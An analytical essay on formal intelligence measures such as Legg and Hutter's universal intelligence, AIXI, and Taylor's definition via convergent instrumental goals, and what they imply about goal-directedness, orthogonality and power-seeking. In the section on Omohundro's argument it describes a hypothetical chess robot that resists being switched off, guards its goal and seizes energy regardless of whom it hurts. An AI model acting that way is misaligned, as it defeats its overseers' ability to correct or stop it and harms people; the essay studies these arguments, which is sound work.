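# Formal intelligence measures and what they imply about goal-directedness

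## The question and the concepts it needs

A formal measure of intelligence is a mathematical rule that gives a score to any system, whether a person, an animal or a computer program. Several of these measures rest on algorithmic information theory, which studies the length of the shortest program that can describe something. Researchers want formal measures because ordinary intelligence tests work poorly for machines. An IQ score ranks a person relative to a population. Legg and Hutter argue in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that such a ranking means little for machines, because machines may differ by many orders of magnitude and their typical performance shifts whenever the technology improves.

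If a system scores very high on one of these measures, does it follow that the system has coherent goals, that it will seek power and resources, or neither? A well-known argument for the danger of advanced AI is that very capable systems will have goals and will try to gain control over people as a means to those goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats the first step of this argument as unsettled, since it is debated whether a sufficiently capable AI system must have goals in the outside world at all. Tarsney does think it likely that people will choose to build systems with such goals, because they can stand in for human labour, but this prediction about what people will build doesn't help explain what intelligence is.

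### Short programs and simple worlds

Kolmogorov complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs a given object on a fixed universal computer, meaning a machine that can run any program. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it with a loop. For a record of a trillion coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the record itself, so its complexity is high.

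A random string usually can't be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits. So fewer than one in a thousand of these strings can have a program that saves more than ten bits.

Switching to a different universal computer adds at most a constant to a string's Kolmogorov complexity, because one machine can imitate another using a translation program whose length doesn't depend on the string. That constant is negligible for the trillion coin tosses, whose shortest program is about a trillion bits long, but it can be larger than the few bits needed for the trillion zeros. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so in practice people have to approximate it.

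The universal prior uses this idea to spread belief over computable possibilities. Possibilities with shorter programs get more weight, and each extra bit of program halves the weight. A possibility with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. Legg and Hutter motivate the rule with the standard puzzle of what number comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58. The evidence fits both rules equally well, but people prefer counting by twos because it is simpler, and the universal prior expresses that preference as numerical weights.

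### Agents, environments and rewards

Nothing so far involves goals. Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, provides a framework that does. An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. A policy is the rule that maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to its next action. The framework doesn't restrict how the agent works internally, so the agent could be a learning program, a lookup table or a human pressing buttons.

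Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong one wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the dollar (or its absence) is the reward. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which earns 50 cents a round on average, against 25 cents for guessing none or two. If the coins land heads 80% of the time, guessing two earns 64 cents and guessing one earns only 32. A better policy for an unknown pair of coins is therefore to count past heads and change the guess if heads come up much more or less often than tails.

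A reward signal works on any agent that can learn, much as treats work on a dog, and it lets the tester change the task by changing what earns the reward. An agent with a built-in goal is stuck with that goal, and a designer can explain a goal only to an agent that understands language. When a reward is used, the goal is "implicitly defined by the environment", as Legg and Hutter put it. They allow that an agent with no objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but add that its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence.

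### The goal in the test and the goal in the system

If the coin game instead paid the player for wrong guesses, "always guess one head" would drop from the best policy to the worst. With fair coins, that guess is wrong half the time, while the other guesses are wrong three-quarters of the time. The ranking reverses because the test's goal has changed, without any change to the player.

Chess offers a less artificial example. The chess site Lichess hosts a bot called WorstFish, which uses the very strong engine Stockfish 14 to evaluate each legal move for up to a tenth of a second, then plays the worst one. Human visitors try to lose to it. A forum thread, *A Stockfish that tries to lose every game of chess*, describes a similar program that inverts the engine's evaluation of positions; one user reported that it always lost. WorstFish does not lose perfectly, because it picks the move that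 a strong opponent would punish hardest, and an opponent who is also trying to lose will not punish it. Although WorstFish relies on the same chess knowledge as Stockfish, both losing programs rank near the bottom when scored on games won. When scored on games lost, they rank near the top and the ordinary Stockfish falls to the bottom.

A low score can therefore mean that a system lacks ability, or that it is using its ability for something else. In *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals*, Taylor (2025) imagines an AI that cares only about producing paperclips, and argues that it would be a fallacy to call it stupid because it makes few staples. Legg and Hutter allow for the same problem when they write that an agent that acts at random has the lowest intelligence, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform ...".

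High scores are ambiguous too. A program that always guesses one head earns as much from fair coins as any player could, but it can hardly be said to want the money. The reward describes what the tester wants done. We need separate evidence to determine whether the system has a goal and whether that goal matches the tester's.

### Utility, coherence and goal-directedness

On the standard view in decision theory, a system has goals of its own if it has a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes such that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. Suppose an agent assigns 1 to tea, 0.6 to coffee and 0 to going thirsty. It will choose a guaranteed coffee over a fair coin toss between tea and going thirsty, because the toss is worth only 0.5, but it will switch to the gamble once the chance of tea passes 60%. As Tarsney stresses, the assumption that an agent maximises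 expected utility concerns how it pursues its ends and is compatible with any ranking of them.

Coherent goals are preferences that one utility function represents and that stay the same across situations. An agent can lack them in two ways. First, its preferences may be circular. If it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, no utility function represents its preferences, because tea would need a higher utility than itself. Second, its preferences may be consistent at every moment but change from one moment to the next. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, borrows an example of this from the philosopher Derek Parfit, though for another purpose. Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pains normally, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. On Monday he will accept agony the next day to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. On Tuesday he minds the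 agony as anyone would, and would gladly have the ache instead. No single utility function produces both rankings. Bostrom nevertheless holds that such a man could be highly intelligent, since his prediction and planning might be faultless.

Incoherence of this sort may not always harm an agent. Bostrom discusses the similar case of incoherent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker can exploit by offering bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. An agent that never meets such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, has little risk of losing this way.

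Goal-directedness is a looser notion. It is the degree to which assuming that a system pursues some goal helps explain or predict its behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps them predict it, and *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) builds a formal measure on that idea. The definition refers to prediction because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to exactly what the system did and 0 to everything else. By that standard, even a stone in a field has the goal of lying there, but ascribing that goal to it adds nothing to what gravity and friction already predict. In contrast, a spectator who knows that a chess player wants to win can rule out many moves in advance. Goal-directedness also differs from ability, since a beginner who loses every game may be as set on winning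 as a champion.

### Instrumental convergence and orthogonality

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals (the things they value for their own sake) would seek the same means, such as resources, survival and control. Bostrom's examples also include better technology, greater intelligence and protecting one's present goals from change. He includes the last because a future self with other goals would do less to achieve the present ones. Tarsney defines convergence more precisely, calling a means convergent if an agent with randomly generated final goals would more likely than not pursue it, provided the agent reasons well about means and ends.

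The claim has two parts. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* follows the philosopher Dmitri Gallow in separating the thesis that power is useful across a relevant range of goals from the further thesis that superintelligent agents will actually pursue power. Someone can accept that money helps with nearly everything and still doubt that a given agent will try to get rich.

The orthogonality thesis, in Bostrom's formulation, holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligent machine might care about nothing except counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Bostrom admits some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

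Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for AI catastrophe uses the word in two senses. They say orthogonality needs "instrumental intelligence", while the claim that AI will escape human control needs "general intelligence", so the two premises cannot be combined. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the case survives a careful analysis of the concepts. Whoever is right, orthogonality can be true under one definition of intelligence and false under another. It is false, for example, if being intelligent includes having good judgement about which goals are worth pursuing.

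Discussions of AI risk tend to run these ideas together, but one can hold without another. An agent whose only goal is to cease existing as fast as possible may be perfectly coherent and strongly goal-directed, yet it has little reason to accumulate anything, so coherence does not entail power-seeking. Orthogonality does not entail it either, since the thesis could be true in a world where accumulating resources helped with few goals. Convergence does not need orthogonality, because even if every highly intelligent agent wanted only human welfare, all of them would still have a use for energy and materials. Orthogonality concerns the goals that an intelligent agent could have, and it leaves open whether an intelligent system must have any.

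### What a definition implies and what training produces

Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligent system a chosen goal may be hard in practice. Readers often miss this. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes three claims: that unfriendly superintelligence is possible, that it is reasonably likely, and, much more strongly, that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. In an informal poll for the post, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose options describing theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the author grants that the wording may have misled people, but the difference suggests that the term confuses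 readers.

A good argument that something is possible can still establish very little about how likely it is. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as idealised mathematical objects and as physical machines. If that is right, we cannot count on a system to be kind just because it is intelligent, but it does not follow that unkind systems are likely. Most developers want their systems to share human aims, as the forum post observes. If such systems are about as easy to build as any others, most intelligent machines might well have friendly goals.

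The same gap weakens a recent objection from biology. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The paper argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That may be true of organisms, and Bostrom says something similar about aliens, whose motives one would expect to concern food, injury and offspring. But it only describes what one process of selection produces. Refuting orthogonality would require showing that no other process could produce intelligence without those values.

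Skill at chess indicates general intelligence in humans because of how humans acquire it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that nobody is born knowing the game, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and observers can safely infer that the person is intelligent. The inference fails for a chess program, whose skill may come entirely from its programmers' intelligence.

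A definition of intelligence that doesn't mention goals doesn't logically imply them, but training might still leave goals in every system that scores well on it. Conversely, a definition may score systems on how well they pursue a goal, yet training may produce capable systems that pursue nothing in particular outside the test.

### Three views

The three definitions behind this debate imply different answers to the opening question. Legg and Hutter define universal intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a very intelligent system acts as a system with coherent goals would. Taylor defines an agent as intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, which makes successfully pursuing power and resources part of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system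 gains from a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, which does not imply that the system has goals of its own.

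## The view that intelligence is success at achieving goals

According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), Legg and Hutter began by collecting and examining more than 70 verbal definitions of intelligence. Nearly all describe an individual dealing with something outside itself, such as an environment or a problem. Many mention success or adaptation, and Legg and Hutter argue that success implies a goal of some kind. Many also stress learning, which would be pointless if the individual already fully knew its situation. Their own definition therefore mentions both goals and a wide range of environments.

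Some definitions fit this view less neatly. The psychologist H. Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity", which seems to rank a quick child above a knowledgeable adult. Legg and Hutter's measure partly accommodates this definition because it favours agents that learn fast. They reject the AI researcher Pei Wang's proposal to include limited resources in the definition of intelligence. They point out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent for having a smaller brain.

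Legg and Hutter quote a definition by the psychologist Robert Sternberg as close to their own. Sternberg defined intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want to attain in life, whether that is good grades or success at basketball. Legg and Hutter's formula replaces the person's own goals with a reward, which expresses the tester's goal.

### The formula

The mathematical version, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence, is

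Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

Here π is the agent's policy and Υ (upsilon) is its score. For each environment, the formula multiplies a weight by the reward the agent can expect to earn there. The score is the sum of these products.

E contains the computable environments, those for which some program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward. These environments can be random, since a program can calculate the odds of a fair coin flip even though no program can predict the result. Legg and Hutter leave out uncomputable environments because nobody could run a test in one, and most of them would have no structure for an agent to learn.

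V(π, μ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment μ, and no environment in E may give more than 1 in total. Suppose that, without this cap, a quick agent soon finds a way to get 0.9 per turn, while an explorer gets 0.2 per turn for 80 turns and 1 per turn after that. After 100 turns the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count, and Legg and Hutter didn't want their definition to include a parameter that someone has to choose. Under the cap, each environment has to spread a limited reward over time in its own way, so the environment determines how much an agent gains by waiting for later rewards.

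K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so 2^(−K(μ)) is its weight under the universal prior. Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations that leads people to answer 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. They illustrate it with a game in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player wins the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will say yes. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that note, so a player who failed to spot the pattern might survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that a good test should reward sensible guesses on average, even if they sometimes end badly.

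The weight depends on how complex the environment is, which can differ from how hard it is. For example, an environment with a long program might give every agent the full reward whatever it does.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor outright. In *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2008) doubts it because the razor supports choosing short programs as answers, while the programs in this formula serve as questions. Longer programs pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Hibbard concedes, however, that when infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity grows.

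Hibbard also shows why an intelligence measure shouldn't weight all environments equally. He considers finite environments that never return to an earlier state, and gives equal weight to all those with the same number of states. Every agent then gets the same score, because the past provides no information about the future and learning is useless. Under a measure of this type, agents can get different scores only if the weights favour environments with some regularity.

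### A worked example

Suppose there are only three environments: a coin game with a 3-bit program, a maze with a 5-bit program, and chess with a 6-bit program. (Real programs for these would be much longer.) Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, so an agent that earned the full reward of 1 in all three would score about 0.172.

| Agent | Coin game (1/8) | Maze (1/32) | Chess (1/64) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
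| General learner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1375 |
| Coin specialist | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.130 |
| Chess specialist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Reward avoider | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.034 |

The learner's score is 0.8/8 + 0.8/32 + 0.8/64 = 0.1375. The coin specialist scores almost as high because the coin game has so much of the weight. The chess specialist, equally good at its own game, scores less than a quarter as much. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. Its universal intelligence is very low, lower than that of a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

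The reward avoider knows as much about the three environments as the learner, but it uses that knowledge to avoid reward, and earns 0.2 wherever the learner earns 0.8.

### AIXI, the top scorer

AIXI is the uncomputable agent that gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure. Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and he and Legg later derived the measure from it.

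AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by the universal prior. After each turn, it updates the weights, lowering those of hypotheses that poorly predicted the latest observation and reward. It then considers every possible future, averages the total reward over the hypotheses according to their weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

Suppose that two hypotheses remain, that they fit the history equally well, and that their programs are 3 and 5 bits long. The 3-bit hypothesis is four times as likely, so its probability is 80%. The agent has two buttons. The left one gives a reward of 0.1 per turn under either hypothesis. The right one gives nothing if the 3-bit hypothesis is true and 0.3 per turn if the 5-bit hypothesis is true. With one turn to go, AIXI presses the left button, since 0.1 is better than an expected 0.06. With three turns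 to go, pressing left every time would earn 0.3. Pressing right once reveals which hypothesis is true, and the agent can then stay with the better button. This plan earns a total of 0.2 if the 3-bit hypothesis is true and 0.9 if the 5-bit hypothesis is true, for an average of 0.34, so AIXI presses the right button. It explores without anyone having to add curiosity to its design. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI explores as long as exploring raises its expected reward, and then stops.

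AIXI gets the highest universal intelligence score by construction. The score is a weighted average of reward over all environments, and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this average. Other agents can still do better than AIXI in particular environments.

No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it and improve with more computing power, but simple brute-force versions need very rapid growth in computation to make steady gains. AI researchers still use AIXI as a reference point. Genewein and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind that includes both Legg and Hutter, use the score to make informal sense of "superintelligence", with AIXI at the far end of the scale. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with the whole method that produces a language model, not with a finished model. A specialised method may beat AIXI on a particular benchmark,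 but given the same training data, AIXI must eventually do better as the range of tasks widens.

Hutter's original paper also makes the larger claim that "most, if not all known facets of intelligence" can be formulated as maximising some utility function. Hutter supports this by restating sequence prediction, strategic games, function minimisation and learning from examples as problems of maximising reward. These restatements show that a tester can express many tasks in terms of reward, but not that a system that does those tasks well has a utility function in any interesting sense, because, as the previous section noted, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

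### What a score implies about goals

To get the maximum score, a policy must choose an action with the highest expected future reward in every situation it can reach. If it ever chose a worse action, switching to a better one would raise its score. A policy with the maximum score therefore acts just like a system with coherent goals whose utility function is total reward.

That utility function concerns the reward signal and doesn't specify what the agent will try to bring about in the world. AIXI would learn to play like Stockfish in an environment that rewards winning at chess, and like WorstFish in one that rewards losing. Legg and Hutter see a difficulty in placing the reward outside the agent, since in people the equivalent signals, such as pain, arise inside. But an agent with full control of its own reward could give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.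 A more accurate model would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that evaluates the state of the environment, but Legg and Hutter treat the goal system as part of the environment for convenience.

A score just short of the maximum is weaker evidence of goal-directedness. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that computable policies can come arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. One way is to store AIXI's actions for the first *n* steps in a table and repeat a single arbitrary action after that. If the table is long enough, the later rewards are too small to matter. An agent that follows such a table does no planning, and once the table runs out, it doesn't even behave as if it were pursuing reward. Legg and Hutter accept calling such an agent intelligent because they care only about how well an agent performs, not how it does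 so.

We can infer even less from a score that is merely good. In the example above, an agent that earned every reward in the coin game but deliberately threw away every reward in the maze and at chess would score 0.125, only slightly less than the learner. Its score gives no reason to think that it maximises any one quantity across all three.

Low scores are also ambiguous, as the WorstFish example showed. Leike and Hutter observe that scoring very low is exactly as hard as scoring very high, because inverting the rewards turns any reward minimiser into a reward maximiser. The agent with the lowest possible score is what they call AIXI's twin sister, which minimises expected reward with the same perfect foresight. A low score also doesn't show that an agent lacks goals. The reward avoider in the example pursues something quite consistently, and the chess specialist may be trying to win at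 chess.

### Rewards and punishments

Legg and Hutter's rewards run from 0 to 1, which hides the difference between failing to get a reward and avoiding it. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, let rewards run from −1 to 1, with negative numbers as punishments. They pair each environment with one in which every reward becomes an equal punishment and vice versa. They then construct a universal machine on which every program begins with a keyword that determines whether to flip the rewards, so both environments in a pair have the same complexity and therefore the same weight.

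An agent that always presses the same button scores zero overall, because whatever it gains by luck in one environment, it loses in that environment's mirror image. The same is true of every agent whose actions don't depend on the rewards it receives. An agent that treats punishments as rewards, but is otherwise just like the general learner, gets the negative of the learner's score, so the scale now distinguishes it from an incompetent agent.

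Alexander and Hutter consider whether a large negative score should count as stupidity. They point out that getting every question wrong on a true-false test takes as much knowledge as getting them all right. One could therefore measure intelligence by the size of the score, ignoring its sign. They don't choose between the two versions, but say that the signed score measures performance and the unsigned score measures the ability to push rewards consistently to an extreme. But ignoring the sign helps only agents that try to minimise the reward. An agent that ignores the reward because it is skilfully pursuing something else scores zero on both versions, and this type of case leads Taylor to a different definition.

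### Dependence on the universal machine

Changing the universal machine can add a constant to complexity. This constant matters more here than it does for long strings, because in the universal intelligence formula each added bit halves an environment's weight and each removed bit doubles it. Suppose the coin game takes only 2 bits on another machine, while the complexities of the maze and chess stay the same. The coin game's weight then rises from 1/8 to 1/4. The learner now scores 0.2375 and the coin specialist about 0.255, so a one-bit change has reversed their order.

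Hibbard proves that the effect can be arbitrarily large. For any environment, such as chess, one can build a universal machine that runs it from the one-bit program "1" and requires every other program to start with a long string of zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2, and with ten or more zeros all other environments together have a weight of less than a thousandth. The machine is still universal, since it can run every program, but the formula now measures almost nothing except skill at chess, and Deep Blue would come near the top. Hibbard also shows that a rival can outscore AIXI if the machine gives most of the weight to an environment designed against AIXI. This environment is built around a table of AIXI's possible early moves, so that AIXI always earns 0 and the rival always earns 1.

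Leike and Hutter show that AIXI itself can behave badly. They construct what they call a dogmatic prior, which can be built around any computable policy, however silly. It uses an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. They call this outcome hell. The prior is universal but gives this environment about 99% of the weight, so departing from the policy has an expected reward of at most about 0.01, even if the remaining 1% holds a perfect reward. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

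The agent can't correct this error through experience. If it obeys, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no hell, so the probability it assigns to hell never falls. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, whereas a predictor receives the next piece of data whatever it guesses. The predictor's bad hypotheses are therefore eventually exposed, and changing the universal machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is to get only every third bit right, AIXI will score one in three, while random guessing would score one in two.

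These results weaken the inference that an agent with a top score is pursuing reward. AIXI with a dogmatic prior still maximises expected reward, though its beliefs are strange. But Leike and Hutter also prove that every computable policy, even doing nothing, gets arbitrarily close to the top score on some universal machine. For agents with a finite lifetime, all policies tie on some machine. This machine gives equal weight to every possible scrambling of the agent's actions, so no action is better than any other on average. A high score is therefore evidence of reward-seeking only on a machine where the agent's choices affect its score and no single threat or environment dominates.

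One could reply that nobody would choose such machines. Legg and Hutter conceded that the choice can alter how agents rank. They suggested limiting the complexity of the machine itself, and expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. That may well be right, but it is unproven, and attempts to single out one natural machine have failed. One could require that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each simulate the other with a short translation program, but then someone has to choose the reference machine. This requirement may also be weaker than it sounds. For the dogmatic prior just described, Leike and Hutter's formula gives a translation program of only 7 bits in one direction. Apart from a constant, the program in the other direction is long only if the policy is complicated, and doing nothing is a simple policy.

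Alexander and Hutter's symmetry condition helps somewhat, because on a symmetric machine doing nothing always scores zero, halfway between the best and worst possible scores. They also suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful. For example, one could measure chess intelligence by choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program. This is a sensible use of the formula, but it means giving up on a single universal scale. Hibbard would keep the general measure but restrict it to programs of limited length in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, since such programs tend to resemble the physical world. Genewein and colleagues also accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

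The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett raises a more fundamental objection in *Computable Artificial General Intelligence* (2022). He argues that AIXI is a mind connected to reality only through an interpreter, so its success depends on both. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he extends the objection to all claims that software is intelligent. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and whether the result is a success depends on the environment, so on this view a claim about software alone can't be objective. Bennett compares the mistake to Descartes's separation of mind from body.

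The objection is stronger against AIXI than against Legg and Hutter's score. The score applies to a policy, which describes everything the agent does, whatever hardware produces it. The choice of universal machine affects the score through the weights on environments, and Bennett's alternative needs weights too. That alternative measures how many tasks a system can complete and treats all tasks as equally likely, but the set of tasks depends on the vocabulary used to describe them, which Bennett ties to a particular physical embodiment. This choice may be more principled than picking a universal machine, but the measure still depends on it.

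In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Bennett (2025) notes that Legg and Hutter implicitly treat intelligence as separable from goals, in line with the orthogonality thesis. Bennett instead defines a system's purpose as whatever the system does, and holds that having a body already implies a set of goals. By that definition, every working system has goals, so we would learn nothing new from finding that an intelligent system has them.

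### Tests that people could run

Even if everyone agreed on a universal machine, nobody could compute a universal intelligence score, because it involves infinitely many environments, unlimited time and an uncomputable measure of complexity. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a sample of environments and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Levin's Kt complexity, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. José Hernández-Orallo had already used Kt complexity in the C-Test, a set of letter puzzles graded by difficulty. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to work out what follows a, a, z, c, y, e, x. The answer is g, because two series alternate, one running backwards through the alphabet and the other moving forwards two letters at a time. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but it tests only prediction, and test-takers never have to act on an environment.

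In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an "anytime" test for agents that do act. The examiner can stop the test at any moment, and its estimate of the agent's intelligence improves the longer it runs. The test also accounts for physical time, so an agent's speed can affect its score, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how long an agent takes to compute its next action.

*An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) sets out a definition of this kind, with a finite set of environments, a finite number of interactions and a complexity measure based on Kt. The environments are balanced, which means that random actions earn zero reward on average. They are also sensitive to rewards, which means that at every point at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. A bad move can trap the agent for a while, but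 its later choices must still affect its reward. This rule excludes Leike and Hutter's hell, where nothing the agent does can affect its reward again.

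## The view that intelligence is the ability to gain widely useful means

Taylor's paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would each make few of the other's product, but both could use a power station. One way to compare them is by how well each acquires things that are useful for almost any goal. This idea grew out of an argument about the dangers of AI that wasn't intended to define intelligence.

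### The argument from useful means

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless explicitly counteracted. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, uses the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more chess. It will also try to improve itself, because better algorithms would help it in every later game. But a careless change to its goal would spoil every later game, so it will work out exactly what its goal is and protect it. More energy and hardware would also help, and the robot has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts to get them.

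Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The argument therefore assumes that the robot has a goal, and can't be used to show that an intelligent system must have one. Omohundro also allows exceptions. For example, an agent might deliberately add a taste for revenge to its goals and reveal it to others, because a credible threat to retaliate deters attackers.

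Bostrom turned the argument into the instrumental convergence thesis, but dislikes the word "drive". Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom also gives more attention to cases where the usual means aren't useful. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs much. A software agent that can copy itself may care little whether any particular copy survives. But even a modest goal can give an agent reason to acquire resources without limit. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check its count again and again, as long as it gave up nothing to get them and had no better use for its time.

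Bostrom equates intelligence with skill at matching means to ends, so he expects a more intelligent agent to be more likely to notice that a resource would help it, and therefore more likely to pursue it. This prediction could be false. Researchers have tried to prove versions of it, but critics dispute what the proofs establish.

### Turning the prediction into a definition

Taylor makes the prediction part of the definition by calling an agent intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals. The words "tends to" allow for bad luck, so an agent with a sound plan for harnessing energy can score well even if a meteorite wrecks its power station. Unlike Legg and Hutter's measure, this one doesn't penalise an agent for ignoring the tester's reward. Such an agent will still want energy and tools for its own project, and its score depends on how well it obtains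 them.

Taylor calls the definition rough and gives no formula. A formula would need a rule for deciding which means are convergent. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* suggests counting a type of strategy as convergent if it contains the best policies for most goals with compact descriptions. But a goal's description may be compact in one programming language and long in another, so the result would depend on the choice of universal machine, which was also a major problem for universal intelligence.

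On this view, disagreements about instrumental convergence would also be disagreements about which agents are intelligent. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Rhyss (2025) presents a paper, written with Helena Ward and Jen Semler, which argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a test that gave agents marks for preserving their goals would be rewarding a quirk rather than intelligence.

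Taylor's measure treats some goals as less intelligent than others. Suppose an agent can use a unit of energy to make 100 paperclips now, or invest it and have two units in a year. An impatient agent values a paperclip next year at 40% of a paperclip today, so 200 later paperclips are worth only 80 to it, and it uses the energy now. A patient agent, which values next year's paperclips at 90%, considers them worth 180 and invests. Both agents understand the situation perfectly and choose the plan that suits them best, but Taylor's measure ranks the patient agent higher because it ends up with more energy. Taylor accepts this result, and adds that extreme patience can also be unintelligent, since an extremely patient agent might put its resources into far-fetched schemes to avert the heat death of the universe.

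An agent that wants only to cease existing does even worse, however ingenious its plan. Bostrom's definition would let us call such an agent brilliant, but Taylor's doesn't, which makes orthogonality partly false by definition.

Taylor also asks whether any goals make an agent especially intelligent. In one example, a group of agents believes firmly in Newton's physics, but some of them happen to want arrangements of matter that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers. Those agents would gain far more computing power than their rivals, purely because of their goals. Taylor admits that the example is odd, since the agents never correct their false beliefs. A less odd example is an agent that enjoys building varied and interesting things, and is therefore more likely to stumble on new physics. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* goes further and proposes that if competition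 and training eventually make goals converge on anything, it will be increasing intelligence itself. The paper warns that this does not guarantee compatibility with humans.

The second half of Taylor's proposal is a way to find an agent's goals after measuring its intelligence. Taylor considers an agent that can go left or right and must then stay there forever. The agent assigns a value to each of the three places. The values of left and right can be anything, but the value of the starting point must equal the higher of the two, because the agent is free to choose. Changing the value of left from 2 to 9 may give the agent a new goal, while changing only the value of the starting point just makes it misjudge its prospects. Taylor suggests looking for the changes that leave an agent's intelligence the same, and then asking how much the remaining differences resemble goals. This idea is attractive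 for systems such as a mouse brain, where nobody can point to a utility function, but it depends on having a good measure of intelligence.

### Problems with the definition

Bostrom's prediction that intelligent agents will tend to acquire resources is informative because he defines intelligence independently of resource acquisition. Under Taylor's definition, the same prediction is close to a tautology, like the statement that successful fishermen catch fish. To use it to argue that a better theorem prover will seek power, one would first have to show that systems that are good at proving theorems also score well on Taylor's measure, which is the question in dispute.

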